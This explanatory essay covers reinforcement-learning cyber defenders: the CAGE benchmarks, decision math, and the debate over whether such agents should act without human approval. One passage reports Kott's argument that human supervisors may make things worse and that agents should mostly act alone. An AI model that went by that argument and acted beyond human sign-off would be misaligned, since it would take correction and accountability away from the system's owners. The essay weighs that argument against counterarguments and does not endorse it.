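# Autonomous cyber defence trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the demand that its decisions be explained

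## Network defence as a problem for learning agents

Autonomous cyber defence is the protection of computer networks by software agents that choose their own responses to an intrusion. Such an agent, called a defender or blue agent, reads the network's alerts and decides whether to investigate a machine, isolate it, wipe it or leave it alone. Companies already routinely automate some responses with playbooks, scripts that isolate or reimage a machine without human involvement when a known attack signature appears. A newer approach trains the defender by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that was trained this way, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks.

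The main argument for training agents to defend networks is speed. An intrusion can spread across several machines in minutes, while the people watching the network sort through alerts that are mostly false alarms. The main worry is that every response disrupts someone's work, whether or not there was an intruder, and a neural network's decision to take a machine offline comes with no explanation. Governments and researchers therefore demand that people be able to get an explanation of what a learned defender does.

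### One intrusion, from foothold to damage

Suppose a worker at a company's headquarters opens a phishing email, and an intruder gains an ordinary user's rights on that one machine. This access is worth little by itself. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) breaks what follows into five steps. The intruder finds other machines nearby, lists the services running on one of them, exploits a weakness in one of those services, raises its rights to root (full control of the machine), and then disrupts the machine's work. Security staff call this spread from machine to machine lateral movement. Firewalls divide most company networks into zones, so the intruder may have to repeat these steps several times before it reaches anything important.

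CAGE 4, a simulated network that is the main benchmark for teams of learned defenders, sets how many time steps each of the attacker's actions takes. Its rules come from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of the UK, the USA, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A fast scan of a machine's services takes one step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert. A stealthy scan takes three steps and has a 25% chance. The exploit then takes four steps, escalation to root takes two, and the disruptive action, Impact, takes another two. An intruder can therefore get from scanning a machine to damaging it in nine steps with the fast scan, or eleven with the stealthy one.

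The defender's useful actions depend on how far the intruder has progressed. Before and during scanning, the defender can watch for alerts and plant decoys, which are fake services that users have no reason to touch, so any contact with one is a clear sign of an intruder. Once an alert points to a particular machine, the defender can inspect its files more closely. If the intruder has broken in, the defender can try to kill the malicious processes. In CAGE 2, an earlier and smaller version of the benchmark, this works only while the intruder lacks root access. After that, the only remedy is Restore, which resets the machine to a clean state and removes the intruder but interrupts the machine's users. The defender can also block traffic between zones at any point. This is the closest action to isolation in CAGE 4, but it cuts off a whole zone, whereas a real security team would often disconnect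 a single machine.

| Action in CAGE 4 | Effect | Steps | Cost to the network's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts; runs by default | 1 | None |
| Analyse | Examines one machine for malware | 2 | None directly |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up a fake service on one machine | 2 | None directly |
| Remove | Tries to stop processes already flagged as malicious | 3 | None directly, but the intruder may survive |
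| Restore | Resets the machine to a known good state | 5 | The machine is unavailable meanwhile |
| Block traffic | Closes the link between two zones | 1 | Users who need that link lose it until the defender reopens it |

Even actions that don't affect users take time. A defender cannot cancel an action once it has begun, so during two steps of analysis on one machine it does nothing about the others. Real organisations also face consequences that the table leaves out. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, points out that repeated firewall changes conflict with companies' procedures for approving such changes, and that human analysts have to sort out responses made without clear evidence of malice.

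### State, observation, action, reward

In RL, the *state* is the full condition of the network at one step: which machines the intruder holds and with what rights, which services are running, and which links are open. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the defender. In CAGE 4, the defender receives two yes-or-no signals per machine (whether monitoring has flagged a malicious process and whether it has flagged a malicious connection), together with the state of the firewalls, the phase of the mission and some short messages from other defenders. This observation is encoded as a list of 92 numbers for a defender with one zone and 210 for the defender with three. An *action* is one choice from the table above applied to one target. Because there are many targets, a single defender may have as many as 242 actions to choose from, according to *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement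 Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024).

After each step the simulator issues a *reward*, a single number. In CAGE 4 the rewards are all penalties, and a perfect defender would score zero. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed to the action it takes. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

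G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much future losses count. With γ at 0.99, a ten-point loss fifty steps away counts for about six points now. With γ at 0.9, it counts for about a twentieth of a point, and a defender trained on that return would have almost no reason to evict an intruder who will do damage fifty steps later. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that γ can be 1 when an episode has a fixed length.

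Training methods belong to two families. Value-based methods keep an estimate Q(h, a) of the return that follows from taking action a after history h, and correct it after every step:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α[r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a)]

Here h′ is the history one step later, the maximum runs over the actions then available, and α sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the current estimate for restoring a certain machine is −8. The defender restores it, receives a reward of −1, and the best action now available has an estimate of −4. With γ at 0.9, the updated target is −1 − 3.6 = −4.6, and with α at 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to −7.66. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using a table of estimates to choose actions. They make actions more likely when the returns that follow are better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO),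 which limits how far any one update can shift the policy, was the most common choice among the entries to CAGE 2.

*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of training rounds an agent needs between thousands and millions, each starting from a known state and running to its end before a reset. Nobody can reset a working company network a million times or would let an untrained agent defend one. Training therefore happens in a simulator, and any errors in the simulator carry over into the agent's policy.

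### What an alert is worth

The defender never sees the state, so it has to act on a probability. Suppose that an intruder controls any given machine with probability 2%, and that the alarm on a machine fires in 90% of cases when an intruder is there and in 5% of cases when the machine is clean. Out of a thousand machines, twenty are compromised and eighteen of those raise an alert. Of the 980 clean ones, 49 raise an alert too. An alert therefore comes from a compromised machine in 18 cases out of 67:

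P(compromised | alert) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

The detector is a good one, and yet nearly three alerts in four are false, because clean machines are so much more common. The 27% is the defender's *belief*, and it becomes the starting point for the next observation. A second alert, if independent of the first, raises it to about 87%. Silence instead lowers it to just under 4%. (Independence is a generous assumption: a harmless program that sets off one alarm will often set off the next.)

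In an invented example, an intruder left alone will do 100 points of damage, while isolating the machine stops the damage but causes its users 10 points of disruption. When the probability of compromise is 2%, waiting has an expected loss of 2 points and isolating a certain loss of 10, so the defender should wait. One alert raises the probability to 27% and the expected loss from waiting to 27 points, so the defender should isolate. In general, isolation is the better choice when the probability of compromise exceeds the disruption divided by the damage prevented, here 10%. For a server on which half the company depends, isolation might cause 40 points of disruption, and the defender should then isolate after two alerts but not after one. With the first set of figures, isolating at 27% is the right policy even though about 73 of every 100 machines taken offline will turn out to have been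 clean, which is awkward for anyone who has to supervise the defender.

A third option is to investigate first. If a short investigation shows whether there is an intruder, and a real intruder does 5 points of damage in the meantime, the expected loss is 0.27 × (5 + 10), or about 4 points, well below the 10 for isolating at once. But investigating one machine takes time from the others, and the intruder may have moved on before the investigation ends. The value of an action therefore depends on what it allows later, across dozens of machines at once. No one can work this out by hand, and RL is supposed to learn it.

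The first practical difficulty is memory. Singh and colleagues write that CAGE 4 is hard partly because the simulator does not maintain an alert after reporting it. A policy that reads only the latest observation cannot distinguish a machine with one alert from a machine with two in a row, which in the example is the difference between 27% and 87%. Amato warns that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

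The other difficulty is that the belief is only as accurate as the detection rates it relies on. In the version of the simulator that Oesch and colleagues examined, the defender observed every action of the attacker by default. They replaced this with detection rates they thought realistic, such as 50% for a new user account and 15% for a new process, and found that performance depended heavily on these rates. The arithmetic above shows why. If the alarm fires on 15% of compromised machines instead of 90%, an alert raises the probability of compromise from 2% to only about 6%, below the 10% at which isolation became worthwhile, and the absence of an alert barely changes it. A policy trained with the 90% detector would therefore isolate machines it should leave alone on a network with the 15% detector.

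### The attacker as scenery and the attacker as player

One defender with an imperfect view of the network faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Several defenders who share a network face the decentralised version, or Dec-POMDP. This is the standard model of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn or act in the same environment. Amato defines a Dec-POMDP by a set of agents; a set of states; a set of actions for each agent; a function T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions; one reward function R for the whole team; a set of observations for each agent, and a function O that gives their probabilities; and a horizon or a discount factor. Each agent chooses its actions using only its own history.

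This combination makes the problem hard. A defender may act well and still see the team's reward fall because of something in a zone it cannot observe. The number of possible policies also grows very fast. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, an agent can have 31 different histories and so has 2³¹ possible policies, about two billion. A pair of such agents has some 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. CAGE 4 has five agents, hundreds of actions and 500 steps, so searching for the provably best team policy is infeasible.

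The attacker does not appear in the definition at all. It sits inside T. If the attacker follows a fixed rule, choosing move b in state s with probability π(b | s), then its behaviour averages out into the way the network changes:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

where P is the simulator's own mechanics and the state includes whatever the attacker remembers. From the defenders' side, an intruder of this sort is like weather. It is uncertain and it does harm, but it does not change its habits because of them.

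A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) takes the attacker out of T and makes it a player with its own observations, policy and reward. Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity*, describe the Dec-POMDP as the subclass of these games in which the agents work for a joint reward. In the purely adversarial case, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) and *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) both model intrusion response this way. In the 2023 paper, the attacker knows the state of the game and the defender's actions and observations, while the defender has only alerts and a belief. The best policy in a Dec-POMDP is the one with the highest return, whereas the defender's best policy in the adversarial game is the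 one with the highest return when the attacker plays as well as it can against that policy.

The best response to a fixed opponent, meaning the strategy that does best against it, can be very different from the solution of the game. In a toy example, a defender can guard one of two servers each round and loses a point whenever the attacker hits the other. If a scripted attacker hits server A 80% of the time, the best response is to always guard A, which loses an average of 0.2 points a round. The same policy loses a full point a round against an attacker who notices and always hits B. Guarding each server at random half the time loses an average of 0.5 points a round whatever the attacker does. This is the solution of the game, although it does worse against the scripted attacker than always guarding A.

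So a high return in a Dec-POMDP shows only how well a defender does against a particular attacker. CAGE 2, for example, used two active scripted attackers, one that knew the network and took the shortest route to the target and another that explored every machine on the way. Kiely and colleagues found that hierarchical entries learned the most effective defences. A typical hierarchical entry trained a separate policy for each script, plus a selector to recognise which script it was facing. This design works very well against two known attackers, but there is no particular reason to expect it to succeed against a third. The model changes only if the attacker also learns, because a longer list of scripts to draw from at random is still part of the environment.

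### The CAGE challenges

The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is a series of public competitions built on a simulator called CybORG. According to TTCP, the first ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and the second from April to July 2022. Both had one agent defend a small enterprise network. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the CAGE 2 network as 13 machines in three subnets. The third competition, from September 2022 to February 2023, used several agents to defend a network of drones. CAGE 4, from 20 February to 10 May 2024, returned to an enterprise network but kept a team of defenders. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that single agents had done well, but a large enterprise network is too much for one agent to defend.

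CAGE 4 is set in a fictional military scenario. Two deployed networks each have a restricted zone and an operational zone, a headquarters has three zones, and a contractor's network connects to them over the internet. Four of the five defenders each protect one deployed zone, and the fifth protects all of headquarters. Every zone has between 1 and 6 servers and between 3 and 10 user machines, and these numbers are redrawn for each episode so that a defender cannot memorise the layout. The attacker starts in the contractor's network, which nobody defends, and can never lose that foothold, so the defenders can only contain the intrusion. New intruders also appear inside the defended zones when simulated users, called green agents, open phishing emails or use a compromised service. About 1% of these users' actions set off false alerts, which could mean one every step or two across the roughly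 seventy machines in the defended zones.

Submissions face one scripted attacker, the FiniteStateRedAgent. It picks a known machine at random, then chooses an action with fixed probabilities that depend on how far it has got on that machine. According to the table that Rice and colleagues reproduce, in a part of the network it has not yet mapped, it exploits an already scanned machine half the time and otherwise searches for more machines or tests for decoys. With root on a machine, it continues searching half the time, and chooses Impact or degrades the machine's services a quarter of the time each. The defenders' actions do not change these probabilities. CAGE 4 as its organisers score it is therefore a Dec-POMDP, and Singh and colleagues model it as one.

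An episode lasts 500 steps and passes through three phases. The team pays when a user's local work fails, when a user cannot reach a service, and when the attacker completes an Impact or a user touches a compromised service. In the first phase most of these cost between one and three points. In the second, the mission of one deployed network becomes urgent, and failed work or a completed attack in its operational zone costs ten points each; in the third phase the same happens to the other deployed network. A five-step Restore in the urgent zone can thus cost up to fifty points if the machine's user tries to work at every step. Blocking traffic to that zone costs nothing at the same moment, because the mission plan already cuts it off from the other networks and failed service requests there carry no penalty. A good defender has to learn this sort of timing. (The simulator also takes a point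 for every Restore, a charge that Rice and colleagues found missing from the published reward tables.)

With a single number of this kind, the designer must stipulate how many lost hours of work equal one successful attack. Silva prefers to limit some defensive actions separately, using a constrained Dec-POMDP. In addition to the reward, each episode has a budget of 50 for Restores, 10 for responses without visible evidence and 20 for traffic-control actions, and a policy that exceeds a budget fails however well it scores. The budgets are Silva's own choices, but they at least express the trade-off in a form that a security manager could read and dispute.

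The official ranking uses the mean total reward over 100 episodes. Silva, citing the organisers' analysis, reports that the winning entry used hand-written rules with no learning and averaged −113 (standard deviation 35). The best team trained by MARL averaged −193 (standard deviation 84). Silva attributes the gap to knowledge that the rules contained from the start and the learners did not reliably discover, such as which actions were valid at a given moment, when to block which link, and when a machine was worth restoring.

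## The argument over letting defensive agents act without approval

Network engineers can read the hand-written rules that won CAGE 4 before switching them on, an advantage that the rules' score does not reflect. Companies accept playbooks on much the same basis. A security manager reads the script and agrees to it once, and from then on it isolates machines without asking anyone. Kott (2023) points out in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* that ordinary security tools also stop suspicious connections and quarantine suspected malware by themselves. Software therefore already acts without approval. A learned policy is harder to accept than a playbook because nobody wrote down the conditions under which it acts, so the manager has nothing to read and agree to.

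Security staff say that a person is *in the loop* if the agent must wait for approval, *on the loop* if the agent acts while someone watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if it acts alone. In interim advice published in August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose any technical control (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). Specialists in network defence disagree about how much autonomy to allow, and two senior NCSC officials emphasise quite different things.

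### The case for acting at machine speed

In October 2017 a NATO research group held a workshop in Prague on autonomous agents for cyber defence. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) reported that defence still relied heavily on people analysing malware by hand, while the malware was becoming more autonomous. They wanted agents that patrol a network and react far faster than a person can. They also warned that autonomy "comes with difficult challenges of trust and control by humans", and one of the workshop's eight questions was how to keep an agent from taking unwanted destructive actions.

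Two of the participants, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar, offered partial answers. Where an agent's actions could kill, they would give a person the final say, or physically separate the lethal equipment so that even a rogue agent could not reach it. In other critical systems they expected agents to introduce "whole new classes of errors". Engineers might understand an agent's inner workings well enough to prove limits on its behaviour, which would require something like an explanation. Without one, they might test the agent until they had reasonable confidence in it, or run three versions and let them vote on the next action.

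Kott's 2023 chapter describes the agent that came out of this NATO work, the autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agent (AICA). It runs on the computer it defends and handles response and recovery, usually without human involvement. Kott argues that there are too few experts, and that sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or faking the link to a remote monitoring centre, which would prevent the available experts from helping. Some attacks also require a response within seconds or less, such as when a criminal takes control of a car travelling at high speed.

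Kott admits that such an agent may break the computer it is defending or delete important data, and that weighing this risk against the losses from doing nothing is not a fully comforting answer. But Kott thinks that having a human supervisor step in when needed would probably make things worse, and compares the supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car. When a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road, the passenger could seize the controls, but the passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert and less capable than the driving system. Kott considers network defence even less suited to people, because cars and roads were built for human drivers, whereas network data is too plentiful and events are too brief for people to handle.

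People would still have a lot of influence over an AICA. Designers set its goals, choose its training data and test it, and supervisors can change its goals and constraints while it is running. Kott also wants the agent to tell its users what it is doing, how it reached the decision and what information it used. These explanations are meant to build trust gradually over many incidents, not to get permission for any single action. However, Kott allows that an agent may in exceptional cases have to contact a human controller, and according to the chapter's preview of the book it introduces, operators will "oversee, approve or modify" the agent's actions when conditions permit.

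Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, give this view some mathematical support. They modelled a network of only four machines: two targets, and two intermediate machines that an attacker must take over first. The defender earns 10 points for every step on which both targets are safe and loses 800 if one is taken over. It also loses 30 points for resetting one of the intermediate machines and 50 for resetting everything. When the sensors were imperfect and the attacker sometimes waited, the best policy could be complicated, with a decision graph of more than 100,000 nodes in some versions of the problem. Booker and Musman conclude that a person deciding in a hurry is unlikely to manage such subtleties. Such a policy is also hard to explain, because no supervisor could read a graph of that size.

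Their solution is for people to set the penalties and let the agent work out the actions. The earlier rule of thumb, which ignores later steps, is to act when the probability of compromise exceeds the disruption divided by the damage prevented. If a reset carries a penalty of 30 points and prevents a loss of 800, the defender should reset when that probability exceeds about 4%. An owner who cares more about keeping the machine running might set the penalty at 200, which would raise the threshold to 25%. This would change the agent's behaviour across thousands of decisions without the owner approving each one.

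The car analogy assumes that the agent is the better driver. A self-driving car's record can support that assumption, because anyone can compare it with people's, but learned network defenders have no such record, since Rice and colleagues know of none in production. The car's passenger can also see the pedestrian, whereas a network defender acts on alerts. In the earlier example nearly three in four alerts were false, so the hard part is often establishing whether there is an attack at all. The strongest of Kott's reasons apply to vehicles and weapons that have lost contact with their operators. For an office network with a staffed security team, the argument for acting without approval depends mainly on speed.

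### How much time a person has

The earlier invented example, with a 27% probability of compromise after one alert, can show how much speed matters. Investigating first was better there than isolating at once for 10 points, but only because a real intruder did just 5 points of damage in the meantime. If d is the damage done while a person decides, and the person always reaches the right answer, checking first is better as long as

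0.27 × (d + 10) < 10

which means that d must stay below about 27 points. If the intruder's damage builds up evenly over an hour, the person has about 16 minutes. If it builds up over five minutes, the person has about 80 seconds, and that includes the time the alert spends waiting in a queue. People make mistakes too. A person who wrongly isolates one clean machine in five would have about 13 minutes in the first case instead of 16.

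The NCSC's evidence on speed mostly concerns an earlier stage of an attack. In July 2026 it wrote that with AI, "activities that once took weeks can now take minutes", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Its examples were reconnaissance and finding vulnerabilities. It expected attackers to be able to automate an entire intrusion soon. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches.

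In November the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) offered advice on attacks created with "agentic offensive frameworks", and its title suggests that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses more quickly. The agency's warnings support the view that attackers now prepare faster, which leaves defenders less time before an attack begins. They are weaker evidence about the time between a usable alert and serious damage, which is the interval used in the calculation above. The July warning includes no measurement of that interval.

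MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects that machine speed is not new. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread between computers and networks without human help, and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. If attacks could already spread faster than people could respond in 2017, waiting for approval was already a poor plan against some of them. But WannaCry used a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, so organisations could protect themselves by updating their computers, without a faster defender.

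### Cyber Shield: agents that act within their owners' limits

The NCSC plans to respond to faster attacks with Cyber Shield, which its *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as the UK's programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". Ministers and officials began talking about it in the spring of 2026, and on 7 July the agency published details, which Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) attributes to Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. Red agents would probe systems for weaknesses and blue agents would defend them, first by finding vulnerabilities and threats and later by fixing them automatically. The programme intends to use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so its blue agents will probably have little in common with CAGE defenders apart from the name, but they raise the same question of who approves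 their actions.

The first of six functions in the NCSC's planned Cyber Shield is "reliable and explainable AI for cybersecurity". According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agency wants AI that organisations can use with confidence on live systems and that system owners can authorise to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes". The other functions are agents that cooperate securely while staying under each organisation's authority, automated discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, shared detection and response, national scanning, and national blocking of known malicious domains.

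This puts approval at a different point from both Kott and the ordinary security team. The owner authorises a type of change in advance, much as a manager approves a playbook, and the agent then makes such changes in real time. A manager can read the playbook's script, but the agent's owner has to rely on an explanation. Using explanation this way is sensible but demanding, because the owner needs to know how the agent will behave in situations that have not yet come up, and an account of one past decision is little help with that. The functions, as ITPro and Computer Weekly report them, include no measure of what counts as explainable.

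Much of this is still research. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not. The July plan had no timeline, although GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had earlier spoken of a capability operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

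Practitioners welcomed the aim but doubted that it could be achieved in practice. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching will keep defence from running at machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, which tests companies' security by trying to break in, said that attackers mostly get into organisations through weak passwords and misconfigured systems, and that many of these are failures of process that an agent would not flag. A critic quoted by IT Brief UK cited a National Audit Office finding that nearly a third of government IT is legacy equipment, and added that nobody can send an agent to fix a system they do not know exists. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on everything the agents find, and told ITPro that a move towards "ungoverned AI without clear oversight" would not be progress.

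These people work for security firms with products to sell, but the obstacles they describe are believable. A hospital that can only patch a server during a window agreed weeks ahead gains little from an agent that finds the flaw in four minutes. Only Marriott comes close to discussing control, and none of them asks whether a system's owner could tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds plausible.

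### Chismon's argument that defence is an organisational problem

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political.

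Martin's account of the post stresses that an attacker's questions, such as whether an exploit works or whether malware has contacted its controller, have clear answers, and automated tools do well when they can tell whether they have succeeded. It is often unclear whether a defence has succeeded. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender works on live systems that the organisation depends on. A bad patch can take down the remote-access system, and a new firewall rule can stop the business from working. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a defensive mistake that takes down the company's IT, except that they would have someone to blame for the mistake.

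Much defensive work also happens in meetings. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists Chismon's examples of getting the money to replace an old server, finding a time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. An organisation has to weigh defence against its many other expenses, while an attacker can concentrate on the attack.

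The point about success applies especially to reinforcement learning. CAGE 4's designers chose the penalty for each failure, but a real network provides no such scores. If a defender isolates a machine and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an attack or interrupted someone's work for no reason, and often nobody will find out which. Training in a simulator supplies the missing signal, but only by assuming an answer to the question that Chismon thinks organisations have to argue out for themselves.

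Chismon's argument is less convincing as a case for approving every action. Playbooks already isolate machines without case-by-case approval, and whoever approved the playbook is still accountable. Chismon offers five criteria for judging how risky it is to automate a task: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one employee's laptop is low-risk by most of these, since it affects one person and the security team can reconnect it in minutes. Blocking a whole zone is as easy to reverse but affects many more people. Restore affects one machine but may permanently destroy unsaved work and evidence of how the intruder got in. The criteria therefore seem to support allowing some actions without approval, but not others.

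For now, Chismon would start well short of that line, with uses such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance published on the Australian government's cyber security site, likewise describes the tasks that agents can automate as repetitive, well-defined and low-risk. Chismon thinks no one has yet solved the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and the NCSC plans a research agenda on it as part of Cyber Shield. The two NCSC positions are compatible, since Haigh describes what the agency wants to build and Chismon warns organisations against relying on it before it exists.

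### What people want explanations for

Everyone in this argument wants some explanation of defensive agents' decisions, but for different purposes. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

| Purpose | Who needs it | When | What it has to make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | The analyst on duty | Before the action, in minutes or seconds | Judging whether the evidence justifies this action on this machine |
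| Reversing a wrong action | The analyst or the system's owner | Soon afterwards | Seeing what the agent changed and which piece of evidence was misleading |
| Auditing | An investigator or regulator | Weeks or months later | Reconstructing what the agent observed and did |
| Assigning responsibility | The board, customers or a court | After harm | Finding out who approved the action, set the limits or trained the agent |
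| Finding faults in training | The developer | Before deployment and after failures | Spotting patterns across many decisions |

Suppose a defensive agent proposes at 3 a.m. to restore a server that the finance department uses. The analyst on duty needs a short explanation, such as that there were two independent alerts within ten minutes, the probability of compromise is about 87%, and forty people will lose access if the alerts are wrong. A full account of how the neural network weighed its inputs would use up the time the analyst was supposed to save. C-MADF, a research proposal for a defensive agent that justifies its actions, has an explicit rule for which decisions it escalates to a person.

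If the analyst approves Restore and the server turns out to have been clean, a backup and a record of what Restore changed are most useful. An auditor mainly needs a complete log of what the agent observed, which version of the policy was running and what the agent did, so that an engineer can replay the decision. Neither task requires an explanation of the agent's reasoning, and assigning responsibility depends on one even less. An explanation may show that the agent acted on a faulty alert, but whether the analyst, the manager who set the limits or the company that sold the agent is to blame depends on who had the authority to decide.

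Looking inside the policy could help most with faults in training, which are hard to detect from single decisions. The defender described earlier always guards server A because its scripted attacker usually went there. In any given round, that choice looks reasonable, and the explanation that most attacks hit A would be true. The fault becomes apparent only when a developer notices that the defender never guards B, whatever it observes.

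Booker and Musman borrow a distinction between three grounds for trusting an automated agent: its purpose (what its designers meant it to do), its process (how it reaches decisions) and its performance (how well it has done). Explanations describe the process. People trust many everyday machines on performance alone, and a defender with a long and relevant record of good decisions would arguably need less explaining. Learned defenders do not yet have that record on real networks, so the demand for explanation is stronger now than it may be later. Only experiments on people can show whether an on-screen explanation helps a person supervise better.

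### Whether European law requires human oversight

The best-known legal duty of this kind is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively during use. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop the system. For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each action, so an agent supervised by a competent person could in principle comply.

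The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably do not apply to most network defence agents. The most likely route to the high-risk category is Annex III, which includes AI systems intended as safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, which would probably exclude an agent that only protects a power company's network. The recital's examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

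Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, and the word "solely" leaves room for dispute. An agent that defends a water company's computers and also shuts down pumps to keep the pressure safe has a second purpose, so its provider could not easily rely on the recital. For an ordinary corporate defender, the demand for explanations comes more from agencies like the NCSC, and from owners who will not switch the agent on without them, than from Article 14. Military agents of the kind NATO's researchers had in mind are outside the Act, because Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

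## Training a defender against an attacker that learns too

A company that lets a defender act without approval needs to know how it will behave when an intruder does something its training never included. A good CAGE 4 score reveals little about this, because the benchmark's attacker follows a fixed script. Adversarial training replaces the script with an attacker that learns to beat the defender. (C-MADF's authors also use the word "adversarial", but for a critic policy that challenges the defender's proposals and does not model an intruder.)

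One reason to train a defender against an attacker that learns is that real intruders can learn too. Someone who obtains a copy of a commercial defender can practise against it in private until something works. Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, a poster on British defence research, adds that military defenders will probably run where poor connections and safety rules limit retraining, against enemies with plenty of money and expertise. Such an enemy could find a weakness that goes unfixed for a long time, so the developer would do better to find it first.

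### Overfitting to one attacker

A small change to the earlier two-server example shows what goes wrong when a defender trains against a fixed attacker. The defender still guards one server each round and the attacker still hits one, but the defender now loses 3 points for an unguarded attack on server A and 1 point for one on server B.

| Defender's loss | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
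| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards B | 3 | 0 |

If the training attacker always hits A, the defender loses 3 points whenever it guards B and nothing when it guards A. It soon learns to guard A every time and gets a perfect training score, but it then loses 1 point a round to an attacker that switches to B. Training against an attacker that always hits B would do more harm, because the defender would learn to guard B every time, again with a perfect score, and would then lose 3 points a round to an attacker that switched to A.

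The learning algorithm worked correctly in both cases, since each policy is the best response to the attacker it trained against. Large computer networks add a further difficulty, because a neural network learns only from the situations that occur in training. If the scripted attacker never enters a zone, nothing corrects the policy's choices there.

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a research programme for the UK's Ministry of Defence. The programme's projects had typically used no more than five networks or attackers, which led to overfitting. In one project's early experiments, defenders overfitted to hard-coded attackers.

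### The minimax objective and exploitability

Adversarial training aims for the defender with the smallest worst-case loss. If L(D, A) is the average loss of defender policy D against attacker policy A, the objective is

min over D of [ max over A of L(D, A) ]

For each defender, the inner part finds the attacker that hurts it most. The outer part then picks the defender for which that damage is smallest. Always guarding A has a worst case of 1 and always guarding B has a worst case of 3, but the defender can do better than either by choosing at random. If it guards A with probability p, it loses 3(1 − p) on average to an attacker on A and p to an attacker on B. Raising p reduces one loss and increases the other, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal:

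3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4

The defender then loses 0.75 points a round on average, whichever server the attacker hits. If the attacker hits A with probability q, the defender loses an average of 1 − q by guarding A and 3q by guarding B. These losses are equal when q is 1/4, which gives the attacker's matching strategy. The attacker usually hits the less valuable server because the defender is usually guarding the other one. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The average loss of 0.75 is called the value of the game.

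Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does against its best-responding opponent than an equilibrium strategy would:

exploitability(D) = [ max over A of L(D, A) ] − 0.75

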